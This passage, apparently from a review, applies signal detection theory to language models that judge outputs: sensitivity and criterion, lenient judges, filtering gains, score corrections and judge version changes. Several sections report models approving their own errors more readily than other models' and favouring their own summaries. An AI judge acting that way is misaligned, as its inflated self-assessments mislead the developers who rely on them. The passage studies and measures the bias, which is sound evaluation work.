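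None of these judgments were self-evaluations. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted which conclusions were right as well as probes did, or better. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe reached 0.818. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized without access to the activations. To show that a model represents errors it doesn't report, a probe would need to predict those errors better than visible features do.

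### Evidence in the wrong order

Moving the criterion can't help if the model's evidence favors the wrong answer. Laubrock found many such cases among models that judged whether a human or an AI wrote German texts. These same models shifted their criterion when the prompt stated a base rate.

In a pilot with commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI. Opus's confidence ratings still separated AI from human messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it had useful evidence but a very strict threshold for saying "AI". The smaller GPT-5.4-mini also labeled few messages as AI, but its AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34. It tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like, which a lower threshold would not have fixed.

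In the main study, Laubrock compared the six open-weight models before and after assistant training (post-training). Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries, but the d′ of the models' answers was often near zero or negative.

Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better. The models' activations contained the ordinary stylistic differences between the texts, but the models failed to use them to answer correctly.

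On average, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). It fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version, but it fell with all three of Laubrock's prompt wordings in only eight of the 18. But post-training repaired several models' answers on another task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true.

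| Judgment | Model | d′ before post-training | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of textbook summaries | Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Authorship of newspaper passages | Qwen3 8B | −0.36 | −1.01 |
| Authorship of chat messages | OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | 0.28 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

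(With this number of statements, 4.54 is the highest d′ that the method can give.)

Probes classified the negated statements as true or false perfectly in all six base models, even where the models' answers were less accurate than chance. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus may have judged only whether the city and country matched, ignoring the "not". A probe trained on statements without negation made that mistake in both models.

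### Why a criterion cannot make d′ negative

A bias toward answering "human" lowers the log-odds of "AI" equally for every text, so the texts' ranking and the AUC don't change. Qwen3's d′ of −1.01 corresponds to an AUC of 0.24, so given one AI text and one human text, the model would assign the human text higher log-odds of "AI" 76% of the time, whatever its threshold.

This argument works because Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUC. If the evidence curves have unequal widths, the threshold alone can make a d′ calculated from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate negative. For example, the earlier judge with μ = 1.5, a z-ROC slope of 0.6 and an AUC of 0.78 would approve 99.7% of good outputs and 99.9% of bad ones at an extremely lenient threshold of −3, which gives a d′ of −0.3.

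Laubrock cites the threshold account of Villuri and colleagues and objects that it can't explain sensitivity below chance. The objection is right, but Villuri and colleagues' own data already contain such cases. They tested 120 combinations of model and prompt. In the 90 where the answers were meaningful words, accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the log-odds were from being centred on zero. In the other 30, the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. Some larger models ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards in this condition, with an AUC as low as 0.03, and a new threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

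Both problems can affect the same model. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models in Laubrock's study gave more than 95% of the texts the same answer. Moving the threshold can make such a model less accurate, even though its answers look like the result of a simple threshold problem. For example, if a model has a d′ of −1.01 and gives every text the same answer, moving its threshold to the midpoint would lower its accuracy from 50% to 31% on equal numbers of AI and human texts. The AUC of the log-odds shows in advance whether moving the threshold will help.

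The accounts also differ on post-training, at least for the models tested. Villuri and colleagues found the excess of YES answers in the smallest model before it had any post-training, so post-training didn't create it. Laubrock found that post-training could improve or worsen the order of the evidence itself.

### What post-training teaches a model to read

Laubrock suggests that the direction of the change depends on whether the training data contain valid examples of the judgment. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but a search found no requests to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI.

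To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles. With correct labels, the d′ of the model's answers reached 2.18 on the newspaper passages and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but with random labels it stayed near zero on both. A fairly small number of correctly labeled examples had taught the model to use evidence it already represented.

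On the chat messages, the same correct training produced a d′ of −0.58. A simple word-count classifier trained on the news articles also got the chats backwards, so the features that mark AI writing in news seem to mark human writing in chats. A model can therefore have a d′ below zero because it applies a rule that works for one kind of text to another kind where it fails, without representing the correct answer and giving the opposite one. A model trained to check its own proofs could have the same problem when it grades its own essays.

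Patching has given mixed results on where post-training makes its changes. For the textbook summaries, Laubrock copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models at a middle layer. Copying the activations for the text itself changed almost nothing, while copying those for the question and answer cue that followed it transferred the whole difference in d′. This suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the models used the text rather than how they represented it. But for negated statements in OLMo 2, copying the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred up to 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed the representation too.

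### Moving the criterion from inside

If sensitivity and criterion depend on different parts of a model's calculation, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tested this on decisions about whether to act. They wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether using a humidifier is wise when a room is very dry, and used a fixed rule to score how much each tool would help, from −3 to +3. They then fitted a curve to show how a model's share of Yes answers rose with that score. The steepness of the curve measured the model's sensitivity, and the score at which the curve reached 50% was its criterion.

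Of the 21 models whose criterion could be estimated well when they answered without written reasoning, 18 were too reluctant to act. This could mean that a model required strong evidence before acting, or that it favored the answer No regardless of the question. The researchers separated the two with reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where No means that the model should act. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the preference for No added between 3 and 4 points to the criterion, while the threshold for acting was within one point of zero, so their apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for No. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after this preference was accounted for.

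Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by steering along a direction in the activations that predicted a model's own Yes and No answers. On a separate benchmark of tool use, this raised the share of cases in which Mistral-Small-24B called a tool from 37% to 55%, moved c from +0.39 to −0.13, and slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers had selected a steering strength that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged.

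They then used distillation, training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the shift would remain without steering. Qwen3-8B's criterion moved from +2.33 to −2.11 on the physical questions. Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any model, although for two of them the data couldn't rule out a meaningful change. Results on other benchmarks are more convincing. The criterion moved toward acting in all 23 comparisons, and wherever the researchers could calculate an AUC from the answer probabilities, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

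Much of the shift was a stronger preference for Yes. On the physical questions, most of it changed direction when the question was reversed. But more than a preference for a word carried over, because the models also acted more on two benchmarks without Yes or No answers. In both models the researchers checked, this increase was larger than the increase from training on a simple bias toward Yes.

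These experiments tested when models decide to act, and no model judged its own output. A direction that makes a model more likely to use a humidifier may have no effect on whether it approves its own code. Testing this would require applying the same steering and measuring H and F on the model's own right and wrong answers. A developer who can see the output probabilities may not need steering, because adding a constant to the score of the answer word worked as well in 19 of 20 comparisons.

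### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied steering directly to self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B chose between its own summary of a news article and one by GPT-3.5, and the researchers treated the majority vote of three other models as the correct answer. When Llama chose its own summary, they counted the self-preference as justified if the majority agreed and unjustified if it did not.

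One kind of steering vector was computed from the average difference in activations between biased and unbiased choices, and another was optimised to change Llama's choices. The table gives the share of choices that each vector reversed, with and without labels identifying Llama's own summary.

| Vector | Labels | Unjustified choices of own summary | Justified choices of own summary | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
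|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | yes | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged | no | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised | yes | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised | no | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The averaged steering vectors reversed nearly all of Llama's choices of its own summary, whether or not the self-preference was justified. A much stricter criterion for choosing itself would have a similar effect, but it could not explain why about a fifth of Llama's choices of GPT-3.5's summary switched to its own. The optimised vector without labels was more selective among Llama's choices of its own summary, but it reversed half of the correct choices of GPT-3.5's.

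Some of these percentages may be shares of choices that stayed the same rather than shares that were reversed. If they are all shares reversed, a prompt that merely reminded Llama about self-preference reversed none of the unjustified choices, all of the justified ones and 88% of the correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary. That is hard to believe, and the last two figures would make more sense as shares that stayed the same. If that is also true of the steering results, the averaged vectors preserved most justified self-preference but reversed about 80% of the correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary. On either reading, every vector that removed 97% of the unjustified self-preference also reversed at least half of the choices in one of the two correct groups.

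The experiment also leaves out the cases in which Llama chose GPT-3.5's summary even though the majority preferred Llama's. A vector that improved discrimination would correct some of those choices too. Without these cases, the hit rate is unknown, so d′ cannot be calculated before or after steering.

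## Using a model's verdicts to filter and score outputs

Developers mostly use a model's verdicts for filtering and scoring. A filter keeps the outputs that the judge approves and discards or regenerates the rest. A score estimates the share of outputs that are good, and most developers report the raw approval rate as this estimate. A lenient criterion and poor discrimination can both cause errors in filtering and scoring, but a developer who knows H and F can correct much of the error from leniency.

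### What a filter gains

Precision is the share of approved outputs that are good. If p is the base rate,

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as precision minus the base rate p, which is the improvement over using every output unfiltered. For a given p, the gain depends only on H/F, because filtering multiplies the odds that an output is good by that ratio.

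In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. The table compares Gemma's verdicts, at two thresholds, with those of a judge whose d′ is only 0.5.

| Judge | H | F | Answers kept | Precision | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, actual threshold | 98% | 68% | 91% | 81.6% | 6.1 |
| Gemma, most accurate threshold | 93% | 44% | 81% | 86.7% | 11.2 |
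| Weaker judge, keeping as many answers | 85% | 70% | 81% | 78.9% | 3.4 |
| Weaker judge, matching the precision | 23.7% | 11.2% | 21% | 86.7% | 11.2 |

Moving Gemma's threshold nearly doubles the gain without requiring a better model. The weaker judge can match that precision only by discarding 79% of the answers, most of which are right.

An even stricter threshold, at c = 0, would raise Gemma's precision further, to about 92%, but the filter would keep only 65% of the answers. The best threshold depends on how harmful it is to discard an answer.

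These figures assume that scores follow smooth bell curves, but real scores can bunch up at the limit of the scale. In Dai and Wang's study of confidence ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave most of its answers the top rating, and even the strictest filter on those ratings would gain only one point.

Lu and colleagues treat precision as the accuracy that a model approaches if it keeps trying until the judge approves an answer. This is exact only if all questions are equally hard. Suppose a model gets 90% of its attempts right on half the questions and 10% on the other half, and on both halves the judge approves 80% of correct answers (H) and 20% of wrong ones (F). Over all attempts, precision is 80%, a gain of 30 points over the model's 50% accuracy. But trying each question until the judge approves gives 97% accuracy on the easy half and 31% on the hard half. The average is 64%, so the real gain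 is 14 points.

Lu and colleagues checked their measure, verifier gain, against real resampling, with up to ten attempts per question and 144 pairs of models. It predicted which pairs improved most, and was more accurate with ten attempts than with three. The correlation was strong, but it doesn't show that the predicted gains were the right size. Resampling also needs a model that sometimes gets the question right, and in the medical-image loop run by Jin and colleagues, the models rarely produced better answers.

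### Why filtering its own answers helps a model least

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. In the main comparison, 21 post-trained models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. Self-verification gave the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Models that were better at solving the problems approved more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

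Part of the difference in gain comes from how many answers were correct before filtering. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 25 points when half the answers are correct, but by only 6 when 90% are. A strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, while the answers it grades from other families come from weak models as well as strong ones.

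The false-alarm rates don't have this problem, but a model can have a high F for its own errors without favouring its own outputs, because whatever led it to give those answers can also lead it to judge them correct.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were. Judges approved more errors by models whose solutions resembled their own, and when the judge and solver came from different families, the gain fell as similarity rose. A judge that shares the solver's mistakes would behave this way. But two strong models may also write similar solutions because both are usually right, so the solver's strength could account for some of the correlation.

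The researchers suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check them while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from self-verification. In signal detection terms, the first check removes the errors with weak evidence of correctness, so a second check that uses the same evidence and threshold would approve all the errors that remain.

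This is plausible, but counting phrases shows only that the models check their work, not that the checks remove errors. The four families also differ in many other ways.

Comparing Qwen models before and after post-training avoids some of those differences. Post-training lowered the gain from self-verification and raised the gain from judging other model families. On the models' own answers, H and F both rose, as they would under a more lenient criterion. The averages don't show whether d′ also changed. Verifier gain can't show this either, because it combines the base rate, sensitivity and criterion in one number.

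Gains also varied by task and were larger for maths and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A finished Sudoku is quick to check, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

### Turning an approval rate into a score

The approval rate, q, equals pH + (1 − p)F, or F + p(H − F). Solving for p gives the corrected share of good outputs:

p = (q − F) / (H − F)

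Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge approves 96% of good outputs (H) and 75% of bad ones (F), and it approves 85% of a model's outputs overall. The corrected share of good outputs is (0.85 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or about 48%. If F were 78%, the same approval rate would give a corrected share of 39%. A 3-point error in F changes the estimate by 9 points because this judge's approval rate can only range from 75%, when no outputs are good, to 96%, when all of them are.

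### Judges that approve almost everything

Some judges are very lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, which wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by students and then judged all of that feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

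A judge that approves nearly everything may still have some ability to discriminate. The table gives the measures for a judge exactly at those two bounds, for the least lenient judge in the study, and for a vote in which any four of the 14 judges could veto a piece of feedback.

| Judge | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the bounds | 96% | 75% | 0.21 | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 46.5% | 0.37 | 1.07 | −0.45 |
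| Four-vote veto | 95.5% | 69.1% | 0.26 | 1.20 | −1.10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught twice as many errors as the judge at the bounds, but only because it was stricter. The two had the same d′, which measures how well a judge tells valid feedback from invalid. The veto was slightly better than either at telling them apart.

Jain and colleagues call this leniency "agreeableness". It isn't necessarily a fault in the judges. Because 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the criterion that maximises accuracy at this d′ would be about −2.3, which is even more lenient than the judges' own.

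Leniency distorts a weak model's score much more than a good model's. If 92.5% of a model's feedback is valid, the judge at the bounds approves 94.4% of it. If only 60% is valid, the judge still approves 87.6%. A developer would therefore see a gap of about 7 points between two models that really differ by more than 32.

The largest error by any single judge, however, was an underestimate of 17.6 points. That judge put Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%.

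To correct the scores, Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's H and F and each model's share of valid feedback, 42 unknowns in all, by finding the values that best fit the 196 approval rates and the human labels. With human labels for five models, the largest error was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote veto.

That is a good result, but only six models had human labels, and five of them had true shares between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each model's share as the average of the other five would have been off by at most about 7 points. A simple majority vote of the judges did worse, with an error of up to 14.8 points before the researchers repaired missing verdicts.

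### How uncertain a corrected score is

Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, add a confidence interval to the corrected score. It allows for chance both in the outputs being scored and in the human-labelled outputs used to estimate H and F. Leaving out small adjustments for low counts, the standard error is

√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + p² H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)

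Here n is the number of outputs that the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs with human labels. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

For the judge that approved 85% of outputs, suppose n is very large and people have labelled 100 bad and 100 good outputs. The interval is then 48% ± 23 points. With 1,000 of each, it shrinks to ± 7 points, but a developer could get that precision without the judge by having people label 200 of the model's outputs.

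Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time to beat the same number of human labels, and more often if p is far from 50%. None of seven judges qualified on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini qualified on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

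With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, the intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

The paper's rule for dividing human labels between good and bad outputs is less suitable for lenient judges, because it assumes the judge makes few errors of either kind. For the judge in the example, the rule would assign fewer labels to bad outputs than to good ones, but the shortest interval requires about 2.4 times as many for bad outputs, because F is harder to estimate.

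The correction works even when the labelled outputs and the outputs being scored have different base rates. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, in its simplest form takes the judge's approval rate on the new outputs and subtracts the amount by which the judge overestimated the share of good outputs in the labelled set. Suppose half of the labelled outputs are good, but 80% of the new ones are. With H = 96% and F = 75%, the judge approves 85.5% of the labelled outputs and 91.8% of the new ones. The overestimate on the labelled set is 35.5 points, and subtracting it from 91.8% gives about 56%, while the formula with H and F gives the correct 80%.

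### When H and F depend on the author

The correction assumes that H and F do not change between the labelled outputs and the new ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which this assumption failed. Two small models answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning with the final answers removed.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
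|---|---|---|
| True share right | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Approval rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| H | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| F | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| d′ | 0.27 | 1.99 |
| c | −0.53 | −1.26 |

Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but its approval rate was about 13 points lower. Correcting both scores with the H and F from Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. When two models share one H and F, the correction divides the gap between their approval rates by H − F, which enlarges the gap even when it is misleading.

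Measuring H and F separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A refined version of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at 15 points.

The judge may not be the only cause of these rejections. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also approved 74.6% of Gemma 3's right answers, which suggests that something about the other answers led both judges to reject them. The prompt told judges to reject reasoning that wasn't sufficient to reach the correct answer, so they may have rejected some right answers for having too little reasoning, which the answer key didn't check.

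The same mistake is easy to make in self-evaluation, because developers often measure a judge on other models' outputs. All six models that Jin and colleagues tested approved their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Suppose a judge approves 84% of good outputs (H) and 50% of bad ones (F) when other models wrote them, but 93% and 69% when it wrote them itself. If 60% of its own outputs are good, it approves 83.4% of them. Correcting that figure with the rates for other models' outputs gives an estimate of 98% good instead of 60%.

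Labels can also go out of date as models improve. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a verifier whose F rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked got stronger.

### A strict verifier

Gupta and Joshi find that verifiers based on language models lean toward approval, but they note an exception in AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores solutions to maths problems. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), it approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 2.33 and a c of +0.89. If it filtered answers from a model that is right 75.5% of the time, it would raise precision to 99% but discard more than half of the answers. If its approval rate were used as an uncorrected score for that model, the score would be 46%, below the model's actual 75.5%.

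The strictness is partly the researchers' choice, since AceMath gives a numerical score and they set the threshold. They also made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. A verifier may catch these errors more easily than the ones models make themselves.

The training results give some reason to suspect this. The researchers trained small models by rewarding answers that a verifier approved. A second verifier looked worse than AceMath, with H = 67.6%, F = 21.6% and d′ = 1.24. Yet Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% accuracy when trained with the second verifier and 52.5% when trained with AceMath. Another possible explanation is that a very strict verifier gives a weak model too few rewards to learn from. Subtracting F from each reward and dividing by H − F, as in the correction for scores, raised accuracy to 68.5% with the second verifier and 59.2% with AceMath.

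### When the judge changes version

A developer who replaces the judge has to measure H and F again. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine learning research proposals. They measured the gap between the scores of sound and flawed proposals in standard deviations, a measure similar to d′.

| Judge | Separation, old version | Separation, new version | Average score |
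|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 1.88 | 3.17 | higher |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 1.00 | 3.92 | possibly lower |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.73 | 0.24 | higher |

Discrimination improved in two cases and collapsed in the third, Mistral's. The separations between sound and flawed proposals are rough because they come from only 12 of each. Mistral's collapse is better shown by a larger set of 300 proposals, where the new version gave 93% of them the same score. Judged by its average score alone, Mistral would have looked much like Qwen, as if it had only become more lenient.

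The new version of Mistral could still find flaws. When the researchers asked it to list defects instead of giving a score, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Rewording the scoring prompt also brought back some of the variation in scores, and the collapse didn't occur when the same model reviewed code.

The right fix depends on how the scores have changed. If the new version only scores everything higher or lower, a new threshold is enough. If it ranks the outputs differently, no threshold can restore the old selection, and the developer has to score the old outputs again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, H and F are almost equal, so filtering barely improves the selection and the correction for scores divides by a number close to zero.

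All three new versions changed which proposals ranked in the top 30%. Between 37% and 59% of that group changed, which is 12 to 35 percentage points more than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version of a judge model with about 200 judgments of proposals whose quality is known. In their test of the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the newer version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations but still separated sound proposals from flawed ones well. When both versions then scored a larger set, the difference in strictness was 0.73 standard deviations.
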